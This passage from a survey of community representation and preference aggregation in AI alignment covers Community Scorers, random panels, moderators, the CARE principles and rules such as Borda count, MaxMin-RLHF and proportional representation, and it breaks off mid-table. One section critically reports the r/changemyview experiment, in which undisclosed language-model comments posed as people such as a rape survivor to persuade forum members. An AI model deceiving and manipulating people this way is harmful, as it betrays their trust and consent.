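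A randomly selected panel also has to be large to reflect the majority view reliably. If 60% of members favour mentioning the stammer, one randomly chosen member will favour the other answer 40% of the time. The majority of a random panel of 11 will favour that answer about 25% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. A small panel can still have authority, as a jury does, but a developer shouldn't treat its decision as a measurement of what members think.

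Members can also restrain their leaders without a formal power of recall. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) interviewed the project leads of three disability organisations. One, a large and varied organisation for people with dwarfism, had publicly supported Black Lives Matter. Some members criticised the decision on social media or filed official complaints, and conflicts like this have made the organisation more cautious about taking public positions. Such pressure makes capture harder, but it can also discourage leaders from taking a position that matters a great deal to a minority of members, in this case Black people with dwarfism.

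### Community Libraries and Community Scorers

The same three organisations took part in an unusually direct attempt to turn an authorised representative's judgement into training data. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, another people of short stature in Kenya, and the third people with dwarfism in the United States. The project dealt with AI-generated images rather than text, but its method is close to preference tuning.

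In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) began with what they call a Community Library. Over three months, each participating organisation collected 400 photographs of its community, sorted them into themes such as education and employment, and described what each one showed. The researchers chose to work with organisations because they have a defined membership and established ways to discuss disagreements. This also avoided treating disability as a single identity, since blind people in Kenya and in the United States may want to be shown differently. The researchers acknowledge that the balance of power between an organisation and its members can vary. Microsoft, where most of them worked, found the organisations through its own connections and an international charity, so a company's network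 influenced which communities took part.

Each organisation had one project lead, who made all final decisions about the dataset, according to Choksi and colleagues. Two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. The third did not, and so lacked the shared experience that Mansbridge values.

For the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, the process started with a workshop for 16 people. The lead then travelled to urban and rural schools and consulted more than 50 members about the photographs. If the number consulted was close to 50, that is under 2% of the more than 3,000 learners the organisation represents. The priorities that emerged were that learners' hands should be correctly placed on their devices, that blind and sighted pupils should study together, and that the photographs should show a range of school activities.

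The community wanted pictures of blind students in classrooms and careers partly to persuade the many people in Kenya who think that educating them is pointless when jobs are scarce. A random sample of photographs might have been more typical of members' lives but less persuasive. This is a good argument for authorised representation, since how a community wants to appear to outsiders is partly a decision, which a survey can only inform.

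*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes the next stage. The researchers gave 100 descriptions from each library to three image generators, producing 300 images per community. Each community's lead rated the images from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community, although one community supplied fewer ratings than planned.

The researchers had first asked leads to choose between pairs of images, as preference tuning usually does. Leads found many of these choices impossible to make consistently. One image might show a disabled adult as a child and the other might leave out the disability. Both were equally bad, so a forced choice would have recorded a preference the lead did not have.

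The researchers then tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model that accepts images, to predict each lead's ratings. The result is a Community Scorer, in effect a reward model for one community. The researchers tested it on 90 to 120 new images per community, made from their own prompts and rated by the same leads. The table gives Kendall's τ, also used in CommunityBench, which measures how closely two orderings match. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. LLaVAScore is an existing tool that uses a model to rate how well an image fits its prompt.

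| Organisation | Phi-4 before tuning | LLaVAScore | Community Scorer | Gain over LLaVAScore | p-value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairments, Kenya | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Short stature, Kenya | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Excluding ties, the scorers ranked 61%, 68% and 75% of image pairs in the same order as the lead. They clearly beat the same model without tuning, so it did learn from the ratings. Their gains over LLaVAScore are less certain. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gain at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Because testing three communities makes a false positive more likely, the researchers lowered the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 to about 0.017, and no community's gain met it. The researchers attribute this to the small number of images,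 which is plausible because all three gains are in the same direction. For the Kenyan organisation with the weakest result, another existing tool, CAIRE, scored 0.17, so the gain over existing tools is even smaller.

The scorers were more convincing as filters. Before tuning, Phi-4 let through 95% to 100% of the images that leads had rated bad. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of the bad images and 69% to 90% of the good ones.

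### What a single rater can establish

With one rater per community, the researchers couldn't measure agreement between people. Instead, they asked one lead, from the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, to rate some images again six months later. They compared the two rounds using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two ratings}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

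Suppose chance alone would give an average squared gap of 1.5. If 69 of 100 ratings moved by one point and the others stayed the same, the actual average would be 0.69 and κ would be 0.54. The lead also scored 0.54, which the researchers describe as moderate agreement. On the test images, the Community Scorer's κ with the same lead was only 0.24, so the scorer could improve before the lead's inconsistency became the limit.

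Most of the lead's changes were by a single point. In the examples the researchers examined, the lead often lowered a rating after noticing something missed earlier, such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. They interpret this as the lead's judgement becoming more refined rather than random error. If they are right, the original ratings contain mistakes that the lead would later have corrected, and a scorer trained on such ratings would learn those mistakes.

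Consistent ratings also do not show that a lead represents her community. A lead who always preferred pictures of university students would agree perfectly with her earlier ratings but might still misrepresent farmers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), based on a review of 132 works and ten interviews, argues that agreement is not enough to show that annotations are reliable or measure what they should. Almost all of the interviewees checked by eye whether annotations seemed sensible, but did not document or publish the results. Agreement is even weaker evidence when there is only one rater, because the data cannot show whether another member of the community would have disagreed.

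The researchers defend the choice by appealing to Coyne's idea of authority, arguing that the leads earned the right to speak through months of building consensus. But Coyne's argument relies on a random or representative group, and he is sceptical of lone annotators. He does list consent and democratic representation as possible sources of authority, so a lead whom members had elected or knowingly accepted might qualify. However, the study's evidence is of consultation about the photographs and the community's priorities, not about the 300 ratings. This supports a lead's authority to state those priorities more than the authority to give a particular image a 2.

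The test images don't show whether a lead's ratings match those of other members, because the same leads rated them. A high score shows only that the model imitates the lead well. To learn more, ten other members could each rate 30 of the images without seeing the lead's ratings. This would take little extra work, since together they would do about as much rating as the lead did. If the lead agreed with members as often as they agreed with each other, the lead would also be a reasonable statistical stand-in for them. If not, members could decide whether they still wanted the lead's standard, knowing how much it differed from their own.

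### When annotation gives people a say

In *When Is Data Annotation Participatory?*, Gillian Diebold and Guoxiong Tan (2026) ask what separates participation from ordinary labelling work. According to the summary in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, they answer that it depends on whether annotators have authority over how the problem is framed, for example by defining the categories. If researchers choose the dimensions and community members only give scores, the task is not participatory, however many members take part.

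By this standard, the stammering association's members would not be participating if the company asked them to rate answers for "warmth" and "clarity". They might have wanted to rate whether an answer treats stammering as a fault. The Community Libraries come closer to participation because each organisation chose its themes and decided what good representation meant. The researchers also used one overall rating so that leads could weigh whatever mattered to them.

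The researchers still chose the image generators and the rating scale, and they removed the most offensive images before the leads saw them, including pictures that erased a disability entirely. Removing these images spared the leads some distressing work, but it also means that nobody from the community decided which images were unacceptable rather than merely bad, and that the scorers may be unreliable on the images that would do the most harm.

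Turning a discussion into data also loses information. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) reports interviews with 18 people who organise public participation in machine-learning projects and convert the results into a form a model can use. They struggled to fit contextual information into the structured formats the software needs. A lead may think a classroom scene is right although the Braille machine is slightly wrong, but the scorer receives only a number.

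It also matters who convenes the community. According to Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image Libraries to Improve AI Representation*, the Community Library idea has spread to Ottobock, a manufacturer of prosthetic limbs, whose library covers people with limb differences and prostheses. Microsoft's accessibility chief presents it as communities defining good representation for themselves. The pictures may well be good, but Ottobock sells the devices that appear in them, and some people with limb differences don't use prostheses. People with limb differences also can't vote out a manufacturer's management the way members of an association can vote out its officers.

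### Random samples of the public

AI companies have mostly sought public input by sampling individuals rather than consulting organisations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample was meant to reflect US adults by age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across the main opinion groups and trained a model to follow them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed less social bias.

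Coyne thinks this probably combines authority with evidence. The public chose the principles, and a language model applied the public's judgement, rather than the designers', to individual answers. Choosing principles gives participants more influence over the framing than rating ready-made answers would.

A national sample gives a small community little influence. About 1% of adults stammer, so a sample of 1,000 would include around ten of them. They could propose a rule about stammering, but it would be adopted only if hundreds of other people supported it. The requirement for support across opinion groups favours uncontroversial rules, and it excluded a statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

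In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a similar exercise. More than 1,000 people from several countries judged answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the proposed changes and deferred or rejected others. In Coyne's terms, the participants' views were evidence, because OpenAI had not agreed to be bound by them. The exercise may still have improved the Model Spec, but calling the exercise a public decision would be the kind of misdescription Coyne warns about.

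### Moderators and the r/changemyview experiment

An online forum has no elected officers, and its moderators are the closest it has to standing representatives. Existing moderators usually appoint new ones, so members show acceptance mainly by staying. Moderators still have power over a forum's data. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) notes that moderators made more than 8,000 subreddits private in protest at Reddit's new data relationships with AI companies. The 2023 protest was also about fees that threatened popular third-party apps. Closing a forum can protect its members' interests, but it also shuts out members who oppose the protest.

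Moderators spoke for members against researchers most clearly on r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted well over 1,000 comments written by language models without telling members or moderators, although the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some comments were written as if by people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

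According to the researchers' unpublished draft, one version of the bot came from a model tuned on comments that had earned deltas, the forum's own record of what its members found persuasive. The researchers used this community-tuned model to influence those members in a way that the forum prohibited. Deltas were evidence of which arguments worked, but awarding them did not give anyone permission to use such a model on the members.

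The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. In April 2025 the moderators informed members and complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers later decided not to publish. Ajmani and colleagues describe participation as a ladder from being informed, to giving consent, to having agency, and argue that each step requires the ones before it. Members of r/changemyview did not reach the first step during the experiment, because nobody had informed them.

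Nobody had elected the moderators, but they had good grounds to object because they were defending published rules that members could read before joining. It is less clear that their permission would have been enough if the researchers had asked first. Individual members would still not have consented, and wrongly approving a study exposes millions of people to something they never accepted, while wrongly refusing one loses the researchers some data. Appointed moderators' power to refuse a study is therefore easier to justify than a power to consent for every member.

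### Authority that lasts after the data are collected

Indigenous peoples often have governing bodies that existed long before any AI project. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and data experts, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They complement the earlier FAIR standards for open science, which aim to make data easy to find and reuse but don't cover who should benefit from it or who may refuse its use.

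Authority to control means Indigenous peoples decide, through their own institutions, how others collect and use data about them. If a developer wanted preference data from a First Nation, the nation's governing body could decide whether the project should happen, who should rate the answers, what the ratings could be used for and when the developer had to stop. Recruiting 200 citizens through a survey firm would not meet this standard, even if the sample matched the population perfectly.

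Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of Māori speech from volunteers to build speech recognition. It kept control of the recordings instead of releasing them openly. Its licence treats the organisation as a guardian of the data, which should be used to benefit Māori people.

The CARE principles do not solve the problem of capture. Members may dispute who leads a nation, and people who have moved to distant cities may have little influence over its institutions. The principles also offer less help to groups without institutions, such as women over 55 or users of a cycling forum, who have no council that could negotiate with a developer.

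An organisation without a government's powers can still set conditions through a licence. Choksi and colleagues helped the three disability organisations write licences for their photographs. Each lead started from a standard Creative Commons licence, then specified which uses to allow or prohibit and which values users should respect. The uses they could prohibit included surveillance and pornography. The stammering association could do the same with its members' ratings, for example by allowing their use in a chatbot for members but not in software that screens job applicants.

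The leads found the choices manageable but still worried about how anyone would monitor the use of the data or enforce the terms. Outsiders can rarely tell from a model's answers that a company tuned it on the association's ratings. A representative who can refuse access beforehand therefore has more control over the data than one who can only object afterwards.

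## Combining preferences that conflict within and between communities

Members of a community will disagree however well it chooses its spokespeople, and communities will disagree with each other. A developer therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one target for training. Some developers choose this rule deliberately, while for others it results from their training method and how much data each group supplied.

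### When a community model takes an answer away

Suppose community A has 80 people, who all prefer answer x. Community B has 20 people, of whom 12 prefer y and 8 prefer x. If each model gives the answer that most of its users want, a single model for both communities gives x to everyone, while separate models give x to A and y to B.

| | One pooled model | Two community models |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people in A who prefer x | Satisfied | Satisfied |
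| 12 people in B who prefer y | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| 8 people in B who prefer x | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Total satisfied | 88 | 92 |

The total rises by only four, because 12 people now get the answer they want and 8 no longer do. Those 8 agreed with most of the population and became a minority only when the developer drew a boundary around B. Following each community's majority can never lower the total, since a community's answer changes only if more of its members want the new one, but the total does not show who loses from the change.

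The 8 may also have the most at stake. Suppose B is a forum for a strict religious community, and a user asks how to tell their parents that they no longer believe. Answer x gives practical advice, and y urges the user to see a religious leader first. The members who want x are likely to include those with the most to fear from the forum's norms, but the community model would give them y because they belong to B.

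The 8 can lose x almost entirely, because DPO training can exaggerate B's 60/40 split. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, they would go from getting x almost always to getting it about 2% of the time at β = 0.1, or 40% of the time at β = 1.

A majority in a small community can also arise by chance. If the 20 people were a random sample from a large, evenly divided community, 12 or more of them would prefer y about 25% of the time. The 8 could then lose their preferred answer even though the larger community has no majority for y.

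Coyne calls majority rule the default way to settle disagreements, and notes that people on the losing side have more reason to accept it when they might win votes on other issues. That reason is weak for someone who loses within B on most questions and never sees A's answers. A developer could divide B again and satisfy all 100 people, but each smaller group would supply less data, and repeated division ends with a model for each person. An easier option is to show B's users both answers. The problem is unlikely to be rare, because Zhang and colleagues found substantial disagreement inside each of the five countries they surveyed. A model for each country could therefore leave many people in the position of the 8.

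### Three rules for a shared answer

If a system knows which community a user belongs to, it can give members of communities A and B different answers. Both communities have to get the same answer when the system doesn't know, when members of both read the same reply, or when the developer can afford only one model.

Suppose A makes up 80% of users and values x at 1 and y at 0.7. B makes up the other 20% and values x at 0 and y at 0.7. Let $w_g$ be the share of users in community $g$, and $u_g(a)$ the value that community places on answer $a$. Three common rules then work as follows:

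- **Weighted average:** choose the answer with the largest $\sum_g w_g\,u_g(a)$.
- **Best outcome for the worst-off group:** choose the answer with the largest $\min_g u_g(a)$, which is its value to the community that likes it least.
- **Proportional representation:** give each answer as often as the combined share of the communities that like it best, so $P(a)=\sum_{g:\,a\text{ is }g\text{'s favourite}} w_g$.

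| | Always x | Always y | x 80% of the time, y 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| Value to B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Average weighted by size | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Value to the worst-off community | 0 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Rule that chooses it | Weighted average | Worst-off | Proportional |

Weighting the two communities equally changes the average to 0.5 for x and 0.7 for y, so the weighted average picks y, as it does whenever B's weight is above 30%. Proportional representation would give each answer half the time, which is worth 0.85 to A and 0.35 to B. The worst-off rule still picks y because it doesn't use weights.

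The main theoretical case for the weighted average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, the theorem assumes that individual and collective preferences about risky prospects are consistent, that the collective preferences treat individuals alike, and that the collective is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, the collective must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Because this sum treats individuals alike, the theorem supports weighting communities by size rather than equally.

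Choosing by the sum can still leave B with nothing, as it does here. Anyone who objects to that has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions or argue that a chatbot should give each community some minimum. For example, a developer could require a value of at least 0.5 for every community, which rules out x and the 80/20 mixture.

### What standard training computes when communities are hidden

Many datasets do not record which community a judgement came from. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count:

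$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate answers, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is their number, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

With two answers, the majority's favourite wins. With three, it may not. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers x, y, z, and 40% rank them y, z, x. (The averages below leave out each answer's comparison with itself, which does not affect the order.)

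| Answer | Preferred to x | Preferred to y | Preferred to z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Borda count picks y, although a majority prefers x to each of the other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this among the rule's known failures. One could still defend y as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

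The influence of z is harder to defend. If nobody had written z, x would have won by 60% to 40%. If z is a slightly worse rewording of y, a developer who happened to generate it would have changed the winner without learning anything new about people's values. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a safeguard: adding a near-duplicate of an existing answer should not significantly change the learned scores.

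Borda count also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% falsely ranked y last, y's average would fall to 40% and x would win.

The rule takes little account of how strongly people feel. In the college-admissions example, a slight preference among well-off students therefore outweighed the poorer students' need to hear about the Pell Grant. Giving more weight to stronger preferences would help in that case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

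They also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, if A valued y at 0.9 instead of 0.7, the weighted average would favour y by 0.86 to 0.80. But A would still prefer x and B would still prefer y, so the preference pairs would be the same. A developer who wants to apply the weighted average therefore needs ratings or another measure of preference strength, and has to assume that a 0.7 from one community means the same as a 0.7 from another.

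Developers can at least detect hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score, then tested them on data in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. For one version of the model, the prompt and answer explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined without labels showing which criterion was used. A drop like this is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting annotators' choices.

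They then ranked answers by the bottom of the predicted range, which works like a worst-off rule but doesn't need labelled groups. In another version of the model, this reduced how often it favoured a harmful answer to a manipulative prompt, from 32.1% of cases to 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, so we don't yet know whether the method also protects communities.

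### Data volume as a hidden weight

A developer who never chooses weights still uses some. When every preference pair counts equally, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of pairs from community $g$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average loss on that community's pairs. The community's weight is its share of the data.

In ComPRed, Kumar and colleagues' Reddit dataset, forums on gender and sexuality supply 52% of the training pairs and history forums supply 2%. A model trained on all the pairs together would give the gender and sexuality forums about 25 times as much influence as the history forums. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by training a separate model for each theme, but the busiest forums still dominate within a theme. The table shows each theme's share of the total weight under three ways of counting.

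| Theme | Every pair counts equally | Every forum counts equally | Every theme counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| Politics | 18% | 34% | 20% |
| Finance | 17% | 6% | 20% |
| Science | 12% | 38% | 20% |
| History | 2% | 3% | 20% |

None of these columns reflects how many people belong to the forums. No column is inherently more neutral than the others, although every pair counts equally by default if a developer doesn't choose a weighting.

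Even if the goal is to maximise total welfare, RLHF's default weights may not be the best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers the effect of giving slightly more weight to one source of training data. Extra weight on some sources would raise total welfare, while extra weight on others would lower it, and the paper proves that RLHF guarantees only that these effects cancel out on average. Under the best possible weights, no such change would raise total welfare.

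Developers also set weights when they decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies a developer with a fixed budget of preference questions who wants a high average benefit but also a minimum for each group. In its solution, the developer asks each group the most valuable questions until the group reaches its minimum, then uses the rest of the budget on the most valuable questions left in any group. The paper proves that some set of group weights would make the same choice optimal without any minimum. In the example of A and B, a minimum of 0.5 for each community leads to y, and so does any weight above 30% for B. The right weights depend on the case, so a developer can't set them once and expect them to protect a group everywhere.

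Counting every forum equally gives a community more weight if it splits into several forums. The science forums get 38% of the weight largely because they are divided into 71 subreddits. In the example of A and B, equal weights favour y. If A split into three forums, each with the same tastes as A has now, B's weight would fall from a half to a quarter and x would win by 0.75 to 0.70.

How people are divided into forums can also give a small minority control. Suppose 12 out of 100 people prefer y, the other 88 prefer x, and each forum casts one vote for its majority's answer. If six forums each contain two supporters of y and one of x, and the remaining 82 people are divided among five forums, y wins by six votes to five.

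*The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) proves that this problem has no complete solution in an idealised setting. It considers infinitely many people and at least four options, and asks for a rule that meets four conditions:

- Passing preferences through representatives of groups does not distort the result, however the groups are drawn.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
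- It makes no difference which person holds which preference.
- The rule does not favour any option by name.

No rule meets all four conditions. The theorem does not directly cover a finite set of forums, but it is a reason to treat the choice of boundaries as part of the aggregation rule. Weighting forums by their number of members removes the advantage of splitting from the weighted average, provided that the developer can avoid counting the same person in several forums.

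### Putting the worst-off group first

Weighting by size leaves small communities with little influence, and models already tend to be less accurate for them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a model tuned with a single reward model must fall short of what a group could have had. Their lower bound on the shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences become more distinctive. They propose tuning the model for whichever group it currently serves worst:

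$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $r_g$ is a reward model for group $g$, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's answer to it. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. The method does not need labelled groups, but it does need to know which choices came from the same annotator:

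1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Before each update of the language model, find the group whose reward model scores its answers lowest, and train on that group's scores.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and varied how many annotators came from each. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy for both groups combined, weighted by their size in the training data.

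| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Groups weighted equally | Groups weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, accuracy for the minority is worse than guessing. But average accuracy per person is slightly higher than in the balanced data, so a developer who looked only at that average would miss the problem.

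They then tuned Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the untuned model's on 50 prompts. When GPT-4 judged by the minority's preferences, the model tuned on 10:1 data won 45% to 46% of comparisons across three pairs of groups, while MaxMin won 56% to 60%. But MaxMin learned its reward models from evenly divided annotators, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on 1:1 data, which won 52% to 54%. With so few prompts, the difference in any one pair of groups could be chance, although MaxMin won more often in all three.

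The majority groups did not do worse either. MaxMin won 55% to 58% of comparisons for them, compared with 54% to 56% for the model tuned on 10:1 data. This means that the groups' preferences were at least partly compatible. Preferences were also compatible in a smaller experiment, in which 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones, since a review can be both positive and short. Neither test shows how the method handles a question on which satisfying one group means failing to satisfy another.

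Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-off idea to DPO by minimising the loss of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is the data from group $g$. At each training step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an amount that grows with the group's loss. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 0.8, one step with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about 0.40 and 0.60, and a second changes them to about 0.31 and 0.69. The algorithm also corrects for the amount of data from each group, so a small dataset doesn't reduce a group's influence.

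Ramesh and colleagues put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. Their method therefore mostly determines which group gets more of the training effort, whereas MaxMin is meant to find one set of answers that every group can accept.

The researchers tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B and a training method closely related to DPO. Compared with the same training without group weights, it improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Two countries began with worse results and were given more weight during training. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data, so equalising the number of preference pairs would not have helped it.

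However, the training data treated each country's most popular answer as its preferred one. A country split 51 to 49 looks the same as a unanimous one, so a rule that protects the worst-off country can still ignore the preferences of the minority within it.

Worst-off rules also have a problem with extreme groups. Suppose 9,999 people value x at 1 and y at 0.1, and one person, counted as a group, values x at 0 and y at 0.2. The rule picks y, so everyone else loses 0.9 each and that person gains 0.2. A developer can prevent this by refusing to count one person as a group, but then the minimum group size becomes an important political decision. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance. They suggest a compromise between the average and the worst group, but leave how to weight the two to future work.

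Noise causes a different problem. Training can bring A's loss close to zero if all its members agree, but if B splits 60 to 40 on every question, its loss can't fall below 0.673, however good the model is. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to B even after it had learned all it could about B. A better measure would be how far each group is from the best result it could have had, which is the quantity in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem. MaxMin's comparison of scores has a related weakness. Adding 10 to every score in a reward model changes none of its predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between scores, but it can change which group looks worst off. The developer must therefore put the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

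Newer experiments support accounting for separate groups, but they do not settle these objections. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, separated patterns of preference when training the reward model. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The experiments were controlled and noise-free, so they could not show what happens when a group's data are unreliable.

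*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared taking the minimum, average or maximum of groups' scores with an adaptive method that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. The adaptive method did better for the worst-off group than averaging did, and its average results were competitive. It often scored 0.99 on a fairness index that reaches 1 when every group gives an answer the same score. The index means little without the scores themselves, because an answer that every group dislikes equally would also score 1.

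### Sharing answers in proportion

Proportional representation avoids choosing one winner. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define it by requiring that

$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k}\ge\alpha$$

for every answer $y_k$, where $\pi(y_k)$ is how often the model gives that answer and $w_k$ is the share of people who like it best. If $\alpha$ is 1, the shares match exactly. Kim and colleagues show that RLHF without its penalty for moving from the reference model fails this test for any positive $\alpha$, because a 51% majority can take every answer. Nash learning, a method that looks for a policy no rival policy can beat in pairwise comparisons, fails for the same reason.

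The simplest rule that passes is to pick a person at random and give their favourite answer. It also limits manipulation, since a group with 20% of the people can't get its favourite more than 20% of the time by misreporting its preferences. But developers cannot run it on ordinary preference pairs, because the pairs don't show what share of people favours each answer. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. In a second population, half rank them y, x, z and half rank them z, x, y. Every pair of answers splits both populations evenly, yet y is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. Kim and colleagues instead work out which shares are consistent with the pairs and build a policy close to them, which gives a weaker guarantee.

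Better data would help. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset directly records which of four answers each person likes best. But if only ten people judged a prompt, an estimate that 50% of people favour an answer has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

Proportionality seems to need an agreed list of groups, and people may disagree about who belongs on it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid the list by training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one of them equals the share of annotators who do:

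$$\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big]=p^*(x,y_1,y_2)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model $r_j$, $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$, and the bracket is 1 if $r_j$ scores $y_1$ higher and 0 if not. If 70% of annotators prefer $y_1$, the reward models that score it higher should have a combined weight of 0.7. A developer can then tune one language model on each reward model. The developer can show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

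Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models can be computationally intractable, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. They build the set step by step, training each new model on the disagreement that the existing ones do not account for. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model that always picks one answer outright. In the 70% example, such a model has a squared error of 0.09 at best, because it counts everyone as preferring $y_1$. But an ordinary reward model can also express a 70% probability, so the test does not show that several models predict disagreement better than one. The stronger argument for using several models is that each can represent a coherent point of view.

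Matching the share of people who hold each view also means representing views most people would find unacceptable. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In one of their datasets, only 63% of annotators sided with the majority on average, so even the best single reward model must conflict with about 37% of judgements. A removal threshold of three times that rate would exceed 100%, so no reward model would be removed. They suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal to highly contested questions is often safer than reproducing the population's split.

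Without labels, a developer also can't tell whose views a reward model represents, or check whether B got its share. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) describes a way to protect groups without listing them, for settings where people rank all the answers and a rule combines their rankings into one. Five answers form ten pairs. Under the paper's strongest condition, for any group of 20% of people, the collective ranking must order at least two of those pairs in a way that at least one member agrees with. A divided group gets little from this, because agreement with any single member is enough. With five answers, a group needs at least 10% of the population to be entitled to even one pair, so the 8 people in 100 who lost answer x when B got its own model would have no protection.

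## Matching users to communities, and the harms that can follow

An aggregation rule determines which answer a community gets, but it affects users only once the system has assigned them to a community. Users can choose their own community, the platform can assign one from its records, or the model can infer one from their wording and past conversations. A wrong assignment can make answers worse. Kumar and colleagues found that ComPO's answers for a randomly chosen forum usually did worse than its answers for the right one.

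### How a system places a user

| Method | Typical error | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
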